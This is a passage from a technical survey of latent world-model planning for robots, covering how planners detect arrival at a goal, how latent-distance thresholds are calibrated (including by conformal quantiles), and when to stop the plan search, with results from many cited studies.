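This can't be the full explanation, because a merely short-sighted planner should still make some progress. In the second test, the dot finished 133 units from its goal on average, and in 29 of the 50 episodes it finished farther away than it had started. The goals weren't out of reach, either. When Singh restricted the test to episodes in which the recording program had reached its target, the weights still scored only 14 per cent.

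Singh tried several other versions. With goals 100 frames ahead, the success rate was 12 per cent for a budget of 50 steps and 14 per cent for 150, a difference of one episode. Recordings are at most 101 frames long, so only those that ran out of time have a frame 100 steps after the start. The recording program had solved 91 of these 6,056 recordings. A goal 100 frames ahead is therefore usually the place where a failed attempt ended.

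Singh attributes the 100-frame goals and the 150-step budget to an appendix of the LeWorldModel paper, and points out that they contradict the released configuration. In another version of that appendix, Maes and colleagues give 25 frames and 50 steps for TwoRoom, which matches the configuration, so the contradiction may be between versions of the paper. In either case, the paper's reported figure of about 87 per cent is for nearby goals, and would be a poor guide to how the planner handles a goal photograph taken on the other side of the wall.

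### Stopping by the clock

A physical robot can switch goals on a fixed schedule. V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for robot arms built on a large pretrained video network, does this for pick-and-place tasks. The user supplies three goal images, which show the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner works towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, replanning at every step.

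The schedule depends only on elapsed steps. The experimenters chose the three numbers in advance, and the planner moves on to the next image whether or not the gripper has closed on the object. If the grasp needs five steps, the arm sets off without the object. If it needs two, the planner runs two more searches of about 16 seconds each for a goal it has already reached. The full schedule of 18 steps takes nearly five minutes. Across two laboratories, it worked in 80 per cent of 20 trials with a cup and 65 per cent of 20 trials with a box.

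When such a schedule ends, the robot stops without reporting whether it succeeded. It therefore can't make a false stop, and someone else has to check the result.

The benchmarks also supply timing information, though less visibly. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the goal is always the frame 25 commands after the start, and the budget is also 25 commands. The planner first looks five blocks ahead, executes one block, then looks four blocks ahead, and so on down to one. It therefore always plans to reach the goal at the same point as the recording did. Similarly, each plan in LeWorldModel's default settings covers 25 commands, and the goal lies 25 steps away. A user with a new goal photograph can't supply this timing because they don't know how many steps the goal will take.

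Du and colleagues report that LeWorldModel's success rate on Reacher was 40 per cent with goals 10 steps ahead, compared with 76 per cent with goals 25 steps ahead. On Push-T, the rates were 78 and 88 per cent. The nearer goals may have been harder because the planner scores only the last frame of a 25-command plan, so being at the goal after 10 commands doesn't improve the score. The cause could also be the budget for the nearer goals, which was 25 commands, enough for a single plan with no correction. Goal distance and budget changed together, so the results don't separate these explanations. On TwoRoom and Cube, the nearer goals were easier, as one would expect.

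### Detectors that work from the camera

The simplest detector would be a cutoff on the observed residual, but someone has to calibrate it. Singh uses a similar cutoff on latent distance to check, before each evaluation, that the simulator produces the same images as the training recordings. The median latent distance between a recorded frame and a fresh rendering of the same scene was 0.01, while a recorded frame was typically 2.43 from its nearest neighbour in the recordings. Singh set the cutoff by hand at 1.0. Detecting arrival is harder, because the detector has to accept scenes that differ slightly from the goal image.

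An image-overlap rule avoids embeddings altogether. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to the object in the current frame and in the goal image, and a program compares the two masks. A designer might require that the area the masks share be more than 0.6 of their combined area, and that their centres lie within 25 pixels of each other. For a square object *w* pixels wide that is *s* pixels too far to one side, the overlap is

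(*w* − *s*) / (*w* + *s*)

which exceeds 0.6 only if *s* is less than a quarter of *w*. An object 40 pixels wide may then be just under 10 pixels off, and the condition on the centres is redundant. For a sideways shift like this one, it starts to matter only when the object is more than 100 pixels wide.

Both numbers are measured in the image, so what they correspond to in centimetres depends on the camera's position and how far away the object is. The rule is also sensitive to anything that blocks the view. If the gripper hides half of a perfectly placed cube, the overlap drops to 0.5 and the robot doesn't stop when it should.

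A third kind of detector would estimate the physical state and apply the benchmark's own criterion. Researchers already train small networks, called probes, to recover positions from embeddings, but they use them to study the encoder, not to stop a robot. Chen and colleagues found that a probe on LeWorldModel's embeddings located the cube with a mean error of 1.27 centimetres. That might be good enough for a 4-centimetre criterion, although if the probe also has to locate the cube in the goal image, both estimates will contain error. With random backgrounds, the error rose to 10.49 centimetres, which would make the detector useless. Their modified training reduced it to 5.10 centimetres, still more than the tolerance. Training a probe also requires recordings with known positions, which a laboratory may not have for a real robot.

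A classifier can be trained to judge whether two frames are close in time, without using position data. Its training data are pairs of frames from recordings, labelled as close if at most *k* steps separate them and as distant if the gap is much longer. The robot is considered to have arrived when the predicted probability that the current frame and the goal image are close reaches a cutoff. The designer has to choose both *k* and the cutoff. Visual-navigation researchers were using classifiers like this years before the current latent planners appeared.

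The physical distance that *k* corresponds to depends on how fast things move in the recordings. In TwoRoom, where the dot typically covers 13.3 units in five steps, a *k* of 5 would roughly match the simulator's 16-unit circle, and a *k* of 10 would accept positions about twice as far away. The classifier would handle the wall better than the simulator does, because two points on opposite sides of it are many steps apart even if they are close in a straight line. The classifier would have trouble with recordings in which nothing happens. If an arm waits for 50 steps, the first and last frames are identical but are labeled distant.

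A value network from reinforcement learning supplies a similar signal. Two of the baselines that Maes and colleagues include in stable-worldmodel learn from a reward of −1 for every step until the current frame is the goal frame itself, a success threshold of zero. If each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, a frame *n* steps from the goal has the value

−(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, this value is about −4.9 at five steps from the goal and −22 at 25 steps. A designer could stop the robot when the estimated value rises above a chosen level, which amounts to choosing a number of steps from the goal. The baselines instead use the value only to train a policy that keeps acting until the trial ends.

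A mobile robot can use a separate network to detect whether the goal is in sight. The people labeling its training data have to decide what counts as in sight, such as how much of the object must be visible. Because a robot can see a door from across a hall, the network's output is more useful for switching from exploring to approaching than for stopping. To stop, the robot still needs an estimate of the remaining distance.

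Any of these detectors will sometimes fire by mistake, and the risk of a false stop grows with each frame the robot checks. If a detector has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on each frame, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm over 50 frames is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. A robot that checks only twice, as LeWorldModel's planner does in its standard test, would have a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, but it could pass through the goal between checks.

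A two-stage rule lowers the risk of a false stop while keeping the frequent checks. The robot stops only if a second detector confirms the first detector's result. If the second rejects nine out of ten false alarms, the risk over 50 frames falls to about 5 per cent. However, the robot also misses more true arrivals. If each detector catches 90 per cent of them, both catch only 81 per cent. The robot can recover most of that loss by holding still after the first detection and checking again.

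These figures assume that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes will be correlated if both use the same embedding and the encoder has lost track of the cube, as LeWorldModel's largely did with random backgrounds. A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as mask overlap to confirm a vote based on latent distance.

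## How is a distance threshold set, and what can latent distance tell?

A latent threshold τ can detect arrival only if images taken at the goal are closer to the goal image in latent distance than images taken elsewhere. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh checked this on TwoRoom without running a planner. Singh rendered the dot at recorded positions, encoded the images, and compared latent distance with straight-line distance for 7,140 pairs, the number of pairs among 120 positions.

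| True distance (units) | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 | 0.668 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 | 0.182 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 | 0.115 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 | 0.104 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 | 0.122 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 | −0.029 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 | falling |
| 150–300 | 19.93 | falling |

The distances in the table are evidently plain distances, not squared as in the planner's cost. They level off close to √384 ≈ 19.6, which would be the typical distance between unrelated images if the embeddings were exactly Gaussian. A latent distance of 20 therefore means only that two images are about as far apart as unrelated ones.

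Pairs in the first band already have an average latent distance of about four fifths of that ceiling. Latent distance follows true distance fairly well within this band, but beyond 40 units the correlation stays below 0.13, so a dot 70 units from its goal has practically the same latent distance as one 200 units away. Past 120 units the average latent distance falls slightly, so moving away from the goal can lower the planner's cost.

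A threshold may thus detect arrival in TwoRoom, where the success circle has a radius of 16 units. The designer can't infer from a reading above the threshold how far the dot still has to go. The averages of 15.92 and 18.52 also aren't enough to judge how reliable the detector would be, because that depends on how widely individual pairs scatter around them.

A planner can still use such a distance in the standard test, probably because it scores the ends of its candidate plans and a single plan can reach the goal. Some candidates then end near the goal, where the distance is informative, but none do when the goal is farther away. This fits Singh's results for goals 100 frames ahead, where the planner reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37 per cent of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6 per cent of those between 100 and 140.

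The table comes from one training run in one simple environment. LeWorldModel's released weights gave nearly the same pattern, with an overall correlation of 0.388, compared with 0.426 for the run in the table. But Singh also measured two other checkpoints, on which the mean latent distance kept rising, by 35 and 39 per cent between 80 and 300 units. These planned much better over long distances, with success rates of 66 and 80 per cent, compared with 26 and 14 per cent for the first pair. Singh couldn't identify the cause because several training settings differed between the pairs and each checkpoint was trained with only one seed. A designer would have to repeat the measurement for every new model.

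### Reliable only near the goal

Two other groups found the same limit. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* maps the latent distance from every position in TwoRoom to a goal. For one start and goal, latent distance ranked positions well within 12 pixels of the goal (rank correlation 0.91) but poorly over the whole arena (−0.17). On Push-T, Reacher and Cube, the median cost also rose with physical distance only over a short range and then flattened.

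The maps also contain areas of low latent distance far from the goal, which matter more for a threshold than the flat region does. Three failed runs ended 93, 109 and 83 pixels from their goals, at positions with latent distances among the lowest 5, 30 and 3 per cent on the map. A success circle of 16 pixels in open space covers about 50 of the 1,882 positions on the map's grid, or 2.7 per cent. A threshold loose enough to accept that whole circle would almost accept the third run's final position, 83 pixels from the goal. The planner ends up in such places because it searches for low latent distance.

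*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) presents similar maps for two large pretrained encoders, I-JEPA and DINOv2, in tasks where a ball must get through a doorway or around an obstacle. Both encoders often gave useful distances close to the goal, but both could favour a visually similar position on the wrong side of a wall. Their distances also had different numerical scales, so a threshold τ chosen for one encoder would mean something different for the other.

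Better forecasts don't solve the problem of reaching distant goals. When a perfect simulator replaced the learned predictor, the TwoRoom planner's success on goals 75 steps ahead fell from 24 to 19 per cent. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) also reports failures on distant goals with exact dynamics. It notes that the usual scores compare a short trajectory with a target state and don't estimate whether the target can be reached.

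Even close to the goal, the same latent distance can correspond to different physical errors. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) measured how far the embedding moved when parts of one Push-T scene were copied into another. Copying only the block's pose reproduced 99 per cent of the mean squared latent distance between the two scenes, while copying only the disk's position reproduced 44 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because the distance saturates here too, near a median of 19.7 for unrelated scenes. A single τ on Push-T is therefore stricter about the block than about the disk, although the simulator's criterion combines both position errors.

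### Replacing latent distance with metres or steps

The encoder in Singh's study had kept the dot's location, but the latent distance failed to use it. A linear formula fitted to 350 rendered positions recovered the location from the embedding with a mean error of 1.72 units. Singh then changed only the cost function, keeping the same encoder, predictor and search. One replacement was the distance between decoded positions. The other was a small network that estimates the number of steps between the current and goal embeddings. It was trained on pairs of frames from the same recording, labelled with the number of frames between them, so it needed no position data.

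| Cost that the planner minimizes | Goals 25 frames ahead | Goals 100 frames ahead | Goals 100 frames ahead, released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 94% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 98% | 34% |

Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the jump from 26 per cent is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 88 and 98 per cent is only five episodes. Singh attributes that gap to the wall. For pairs equally far apart in a straight line, the learned cost was 24 per cent higher when the wall lay between them, while squared latent distance was 4 per cent lower. The distance between decoded positions does not account for the wall.

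Either replacement also makes a threshold easier to interpret. If a task tolerates an error of 4 centimetres, a designer can set the threshold to 4 centimetres, and it will mean the same thing for another goal or another encoder. A τ of 9 has no meaning until someone measures which physical errors it allows. A planner can also compare a number of steps with the remaining budget when deciding whether to give up on a goal.

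An estimate in steps can be longer than the trip needs to take, because the network learns how long the recorded behaviour took. With the learned cost, the dot typically reached goals 100 frames ahead in 24 to 49 steps, so an estimate of 100 steps may be two to four times too long for a planner that moves more directly.

The cost function that works best for steering also may not be the best for detecting arrival. The step network's average error on new recordings was 12.8 frames. At its typical speed, the dot travels the 16-unit success radius in about six steps, so a six-step cutoff would be well below that average error. The average includes pairs at all separations, and the error may be smaller near the goal. Still, decoded position looks safer for stopping in TwoRoom because its error is about a ninth of the success radius, though it was slightly worse for steering.

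#### Why the training data should include imagined embeddings

Singh first trained the step network only on embeddings of camera frames. During planning, one of its two inputs comes from the predictor instead, and predicted embeddings can differ from anything the encoder produces. Switching from encoded to predicted embeddings raised the network's error by only 3 per cent on Singh's own model, but by 74 per cent on the released weights, whose predictor is less accurate. A small network's outputs can be wildly wrong on inputs unlike its training data, and the planner then selects whichever plans score best on those outputs.

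Training on both kinds of embedding reduced the growth to 11 per cent, but success on distant goals reached only 34 per cent, about half of what the linear position formula achieved on the same weights. Imagined embeddings in the training data therefore seem necessary when the predictor drifts, but they weren't sufficient here. The 98 per cent result came from a network trained without imagined embeddings, on a model whose predictor was accurate enough to make them unnecessary.

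A detector that checks the current camera frame should instead be trained on real frames, because both of its inputs come from the encoder. Likewise, a plain τ chosen from camera frames applies only to observed residuals, so a designer who wants to screen plans before execution has to choose another τ from predicted residuals.

### Distances along the latent manifold

Another fix keeps latent distance but measures it along a curved surface, or manifold, instead of in a straight line. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* proposes that embeddings lie near such a surface. Over short stretches the surface is nearly flat, so straight-line distance is accurate. Over longer stretches it can curve back towards the goal embedding, just as two points far apart along a coiled rope can sit close together on neighbouring coils. This would explain the low-cost areas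 far from the goal.

To estimate the distance along the surface, the method encodes 5,000 training images and links two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The distance from a predicted embedding to the goal is the length of the shortest chain of links between them. If the two lie within each other's neighbourhood, the method uses the ordinary distance instead.

This raised success from 27 to 95 per cent on TwoRoom goals 75 steps ahead, and from 81 to 100 per cent on Reacher goals 100 steps ahead. The gains were smaller on tasks where a robot has to push or grasp something, from 35 to 51 per cent on Cube and from 13 to 28 per cent on Push-T at 100 steps. The paper suggests that contact makes these tasks harder, because a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks much like one holding it but cannot lift it. Quadrupling the number of candidates under the old cost function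 added at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

The chain length helps with setting thresholds because it keeps growing with physical distance, so a large value indicates a distant goal. It is still in latent units, which a designer would have to calibrate. It also can't show that a goal is unreachable. If the links leave the images in separate groups, the algorithm adds the shortest missing links until all the images are connected, so every goal gets a finite distance.

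Mylonas and Spyropoulos kept the straight-line distance but trained a small network to adjust the embeddings before measuring it. They started the ball near the goal, where the raw distance works, recorded its runs, and trained the network to give later frames of a successful run a lower cost than earlier ones. Then they moved the starting positions farther from the goal and repeated the process. Success rose from 54 to 98 per cent in the doorway task and from 82 to 96 per cent in the maze. This training teaches only the order of states, so the adjusted cost has no physical unit.

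Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, instead drop directions of the embedding. They fit a linear model of how embeddings change between steps in the recordings, keep the *k* directions that the model predicts with the least uncertainty, and measure distance only in those. With a longer planning horizon, this improved navigation by up to 54.7 points, though Push-T needed all 192 directions. Dropping directions also changes the scale of the distances. By the same Gaussian reasoning as before, unrelated images would be about √(2*k*) apart, which is 4 for *k* = 8, so a τ of 5 that was strict in the full space would accept most images.

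### Noise floors, fractions of the starting distance and values per goal

A designer who keeps the ordinary latent distance can set the threshold τ in several ways. The simplest is to start from the noise floor, which is the latent distance between different images of the same physical state. If τ is below this floor, the controller would miss arrivals even if the robot reproduced the goal exactly.

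In a simulator the floor is close to zero, as in Singh's rendering check, because the same state gives the same image. A real camera adds sensor noise, shadows and small shifts in lighting. Jang and Ryoo explain that the encoder may amplify these because the training term that prevents collapse pushes every direction of the embedding to vary, so directions with nothing useful to encode end up encoding noise.

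Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 192 directions vary independently from one photograph to the next while the others stay the same. Each of the 20 adds 2 to the squared distance on average, so two photographs of the same scene are about √40 ≈ 6.3 apart. A threshold of 5 would then reject about nine in ten perfect arrivals. To measure the actual distances, a user can restore the same scene several times and photograph it each time. These distances give a lower limit for τ, but they don't show how high τ can go before near misses also pass.

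Another option is a fraction of the starting distance. Du and colleagues plot the progress of their controller with the normalized distance

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*_g‖ / ‖*z*₀ − *z*_g‖

where *z*₀, *z*ₜ and *z*_g are the embeddings of the first frame, the current frame and the goal. The value starts at 1 and reaches 0 if the current image matches the goal image. They use it only for plotting. A designer could turn it into a stopping rule, such as "stop when *d*ₜ falls below 0.5", and the rule would at least survive a change of encoder that multiplied all distances by ten.

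In Singh's table, average latent distance drops only from 20.68 to 19.68 as a dot moves from 110 to 50 units from its goal, so *d*ₜ is still 0.95 after the dot has covered more than half the way. For starts 50 and 110 units away, the cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to latent distances of 9.8 and 10.3. For all but the nearest goals, the rule is practically a fixed threshold of about 10. For near goals, it becomes needlessly stricter. A dot that starts 10 units away has already succeeded, but it must still halve its latent distance before stopping. If the first frame is identical to the goal image, *d*ₜ is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

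Reaching a distant goal may also require first moving away from it, as *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) points out. A rule that treats a rising *d*ₜ as failure would then stop a robot that is on the correct route.

A third option is to set a separate threshold for each goal. The graph method already computes a similar value, its neighbourhood radius, but uses it only to decide when straight-line distance is accurate enough. This radius is the distance from the goal to its 15th-nearest training image, so it is small where the recordings contain many similar images and large where they contain few. If 5,000 images covered the floor of TwoRoom evenly, and latent neighbours were also physical neighbours, the nearest 15 would lie within about 5 pixels of the goal. That would be a much stricter arrival threshold than the simulator's 16 pixels.

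A user can also supply several images per goal. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define a condition such as "the object is not in the gripper" by a set of example images and a distance threshold. The condition holds if the current image is within the threshold of at least one example. In their illustration, the threshold is 0.409 and the distances over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The condition correctly fails on the fourth frame, where the gripper has grasped the object. But the third frame passes by only 0.006, and with a threshold of 0.43 the fourth would have passed too. Choosing the threshold by eye is risky when margins are this small, and Kapoor and colleagues calibrate it on data.

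### Setting the threshold from measured cases

The quantile method, known in statistics as conformal prediction, sets τ from cases whose outcome someone has checked. To limit missed stops, the designer collects *n* true arrivals, for example scenes in which a ruler or the simulator confirms that the cube is within 4 centimetres of its mark. The designer records the latent distance to the goal image in each case and sorts the results. For a miss rate of at most α, τ is the distance at position

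⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 arrivals and a miss rate of 10 per cent, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so τ is the 90th smallest distance. The reasoning needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A new arrival is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of old and new cases together, so it has a 90 per cent chance of landing in one of the first 90. If it does, its distance is no larger than τ and the robot stops.

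To limit false stops, the designer does the same with near misses, such as trials where the cube lies 4 to 8 centimetres from its mark. With 99 near misses and a false-stop rate of 5 per cent, τ is the 5th smallest latent distance, and the robot stops only when its distance is below τ. A new near miss has a 5 per cent chance of ranking among the five smallest of the resulting 100 distances, and so of falling below τ.

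The two requirements may conflict. Suppose the 90th smallest arrival distance is 9.0 and the 5th smallest near-miss distance is 7.5. Catching enough arrivals requires a τ of at least 9.0, but avoiding enough false stops requires a τ of at most 7.5, so no single τ does both. The designer must accept more errors of one kind, find a better measure, or stop below 7.5, continue above 9.0, and check other evidence in between, such as the overlap of object masks. If the near-miss distance is larger than the arrival distance, any τ between them meets both requirements.

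The definition of a near miss affects the result as much as the arithmetic does. If the designer collects cases with the cube 30 centimetres away, the 5th smallest distance will probably be high, but the 5 per cent figure does not cover a cube that is 5 centimetres off.

The method needs at least 9 arrivals to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10 per cent, and at least 19 near misses to guarantee a false-stop rate of at most 5 per cent. These rates are averages over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With a 10 per cent target and one set of 99 independent arrivals, the true miss rate will usually lie between 5 and 16 per cent.

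#### A test with a pouring robot

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tried the method on a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a latent world model predicted the probability of a spill before each movement. If the probability was above a threshold, the arm held still. One model used only a camera, and a second also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger.

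They recorded 50 movements that caused a spill and allowed the robot to mistakenly approve at most 12 per cent of such movements. The formula above sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest spill probability that the model assigned to the recorded movements. This was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the model without it, which had often assigned these spills a very low probability.

In new trials with a full bottle, both models spilled rice in 7 of 50 attempts (14 per cent), close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the model with touch allowed 60 per cent of the pours and the camera-only model 18 per cent. Calibration gave both models about the same rate of dangerous errors, but the weaker camera-only model blocked far more harmless movements. Similarly, a threshold on a poor latent distance can meet its target for false stops if the controller hardly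 ever stops.

#### One decision per episode

These calculations cover a single check, but the risk of a false stop grows with each check in an episode. To account for this, the designer can treat each failed episode as one case and record the smallest latent distance across its checks. With 99 failed episodes, the designer then sets the threshold at the 5th smallest of these minima.

Failure detection uses the reverse of this rule, raising an alarm when a score is too high. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) takes the maximum score over each successful run and calls this approach simple but conservative, since one unusual frame determines a whole run's value. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each task, at the 90th percentile of these maxima. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) varies the threshold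 over the episode and omits the correction from *n* to *n* + 1, which makes the error rate approximate.

### When the new case is unlike the old ones

The quantile method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to have come in any order. The new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places only if this assumption holds. Kim and colleagues met it about as well as a laboratory can, using the same arm and pouring policy in calibration and testing.

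In practice it often fails. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several reasons, including correlation between successive measurements, hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings. Because successive measurements are correlated, 99 consecutive frames of one arrival are closer to one case than to 99.

If the near misses used for calibration are random frames from recordings, few of them will come from areas where latent distance is misleadingly low. The planner minimizes latent distance, which steers it toward those areas. Its failures will therefore have smaller latent distances than the near misses, and the real rate of false stops will be higher than 5 per cent. The near misses should instead come from runs of the same planner, and the calibration must be repeated if the planner or cost function changes.

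Unfamiliar goals violate the assumption most directly. Suppose all 99 arrivals come from goals photographed in daylight, τ is 9.0, and a user then supplies a goal photographed under a lamp. If the change in lighting alone puts matching scenes at a latent distance of 11, the robot will miss every arrival at this goal, regardless of the calibrated miss rate. An average can hide the same failure among familiar goals, because a miss rate of 10 per cent could mean that the robot detects every arrival at nine goals and none at the tenth.

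Calibrating each goal separately would avoid this, but a user with a new photograph has no checked arrivals for it. A workable compromise is to collect one checked arrival from each of 99 different goals. Each goal then counts as one case, and the 10 per cent applies to a new goal from the same source as those 99, for example one with the same table, camera and kinds of object. For a goal from another source, the figure doesn't apply until someone has checked new arrivals from that source.

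## Should the search for a plan stop once a plan looks good enough?

Stopping the search early saves computation. On some tasks it also produces better plans, because late rounds can replace a plan that works with one that only has a lower predicted residual. Choosing when to stop is the hard part, and setting the number of rounds by measured task success works fairly well, while using the predicted residual works badly.

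### What three stopping rules save

The cross-entropy method scores a new batch of action sequences in each round, and the batches are the same size, so each skipped round saves the same amount of scoring. A designer can end the search after a fixed number of rounds, when the predicted residual falls below τ, or when the residual stops improving.

Planners usually stop after a fixed number of search rounds, and the customary 30 are more than many tasks need. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) chose the number separately for each combination of model and task in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*. They ran a small budget and the full 9,000 sequences on the same practice episodes and counted the episodes that only one of the two solved. They accepted the small budget if the estimated probability that it lowered the success rate by at most two percentage points reached 95 per cent, and otherwise tried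 a larger one. Over 16 combinations, the accepted budgets ranged from 3.3 to 80 per cent of the full search and averaged 30 per cent. In 14 of the 16, the success rate on new episodes was at most two points below that of the full search. LeWorldModel needed 4 rounds on Cube and 24 on Reacher.

Planning time falls less than the number of sequences does. For one model on Cube, cutting the sequences fifteenfold, from 9,000 to 600, reduced planning time about threefold, from 34.28 to 10.93 seconds per episode. Li and colleagues also found a way to speed up planning without stopping early. Several planners encode the current frame and the goal image again in every round, and encoding them only once made a 30-round search up to 2.45 times as fast without changing the chosen actions.

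The saving from the second rule depends on how fast the predicted residual falls. Suppose it falls a hundredfold over 30 rounds at a constant rate, or about 14 per cent per round. Setting τ to a tenth of the starting value then ends the search after 15 rounds. If the residual never falls below τ, the search never ends, so the rule needs a cap on the number of rounds.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the third rule in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*. Their planner stopped once the smoothed average cost of the elites had improved by less than 1 per cent in each of two successive rounds. On LeWorldModel's four tasks, the search ended after 22 to 28 of the 30 rounds on average. When they tracked the best candidate instead of the average, it ended after 9 to 16 rounds with about the same success and used roughly half to two thirds fewer sequences. Success with both versions stayed within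 about four points of that with the best fixed number of rounds. The largest shortfall was on Cube, where a fixed search did best with 10 rounds and the average-cost rule ran for 28.

### Executing the plan after every round

A search normally returns only its final plan. Tian and colleagues instead executed the plan after every round, always from the same starting state, so they could tell when a search had found a working plan and whether later rounds kept it. Their main test used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a pretrained vision network, on a task called Wall, in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. The test included 148 problems and did not allow replanning.

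Success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same curve in 250 runs, with 57.6 per cent success at round 11 and 35.6 per cent at round 30. Under their no-improvement rule, the search continued past the peak, to 29 rounds on average, because the cost never stopped improving for long, and 36.4 per cent of runs succeeded.

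Tian and colleagues call a plan "adversarial" if it succeeds in the model's forecast but fails in the simulator, after adversarial examples, which are images optimized until a classifier mislabels them. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems its final plan fails, among those it solved in at least one round. On Wall, the planner solved 122 of the 148 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed 64 of those, a rate of 52 per cent. A planner that stopped at the right round for each problem would have solved 82 per cent of all the problems.

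They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. MPPI, the second planner in the table, takes an average of all its candidates, giving more weight to those with a lower cost. JEPA-WM is the model that Terver and colleagues released.

| Model and task | Adversarial rate, cross-entropy method | Adversarial rate, MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | 47% | – |
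| LeWorldModel, Cube | 16% | 17% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 8% | – |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | 6% | – |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 0% | – |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% | – |

Seven combinations lost 14 to 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent.

The rate probably overstates the harm, since each problem has 30 chances to be solved by luck. On Cube, the final plan failed on 25 of the 152 problems solved in at least one round, but success fell only from 68 per cent at the best round to 64 per cent at the last. A high rate doesn't imply that a planner should stop earlier. On Reacher, the final plan failed on 47 per cent of such problems without replanning, but with replanning Zhang and colleagues got their best fixed-length result by running all 30 rounds.

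To see why plans get worse, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall and compared their predicted costs with the costs of the frames they reached. At round 10, 85 per cent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to the real outcome, but by round 20 this had fallen to 44 per cent. The rest was model error, so by round 20 the planner was selecting mostly for plans whose costs the model underestimated.

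### A low predicted cost doesn't identify a working plan

Once an earlier round has solved a problem, predicted cost barely distinguishes later plans that still work from those that have begun to fail. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this separation. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan has a higher predicted cost than a randomly chosen working one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. A τ that accepts 90 per cent of the working plans would therefore probably accept about the same share of the failing ones.

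A stricter τ can worsen results. Tian and colleagues compared working plans with the failing final plans for the same problems, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost in all 61 comparable cases on Wall and all 21 on Cube. In one scene from *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), a learned planner succeeded with four updates per plan and a predicted cost of 19.7, but failed with eight updates and a predicted cost of 10.3. A τ of 15 would have rejected the plan that worked and accepted the one that didn't, although later decisions in the episode may have contributed to the failure.

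Calibrating τ on expert demonstrations doesn't avoid this. In a Push-T example from *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), the expert's actions had a predicted cost of 4.75. The cross-entropy method found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's. That plan may or may not have worked, but any τ loose enough to accept the expert's actions would have accepted it too.

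Other scores did little better. The distance from the predicted final embedding to its nearest neighbour in the training data had an AUROC below 0.5 on both tasks, and other novelty scores reached at most 0.63. The predicted endings of failing plans look like ordinary training frames because the search selects plans whose predicted endings resemble the goal.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only the sequence of predicted costs can guarantee the best stopping point. For example, two problems could have identical predicted costs in every round, but continuing past round 20 could lower the chance of success from 80 to 50 per cent in one and raise it from 50 to 80 per cent in the other. A deterministic rule would stop at the same round in both, so it would lose 30 percentage points on one of them. Choosing between stopping and continuing by coin toss would lose an average of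 15 points on each. The proof constructs such a pair, but the experiments don't show that one occurs in practice.

A camera frame taken after the robot has moved contains more information. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) examined 52 failures of LeWorldModel on Cube. In 35 of them, the predicted cost was low before execution, then rose sharply when the planner received a new frame and started a new search. Some rise is normal because this compares the last round of one search with the first round of the next. The other 17 failures did not show this pattern, so checking for it would have missed about a third of the 52.

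### The round-trip check

Since no score reliably picks out the bad plans, Tian and colleagues changed the objective that the planner minimizes. They trained a small network to estimate, from two consecutive embeddings, the sum of the five motor commands between them. During the search, the planner applies this network to the predicted embeddings and compares the estimated sum with the sum of the commands it planned. If the model predicts a small movement from a plan full of large commands, the two sums won't match.

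The network estimates only the sum of the commands because their order often does not affect the final position. A step left followed by a step right ends in the same place as the reverse. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96 per cent of the variance in the sums, while a similar network for individual commands did no better than predicting their average.

The new cost is

predicted cost + β × (σ_c / σ_r) × *r*

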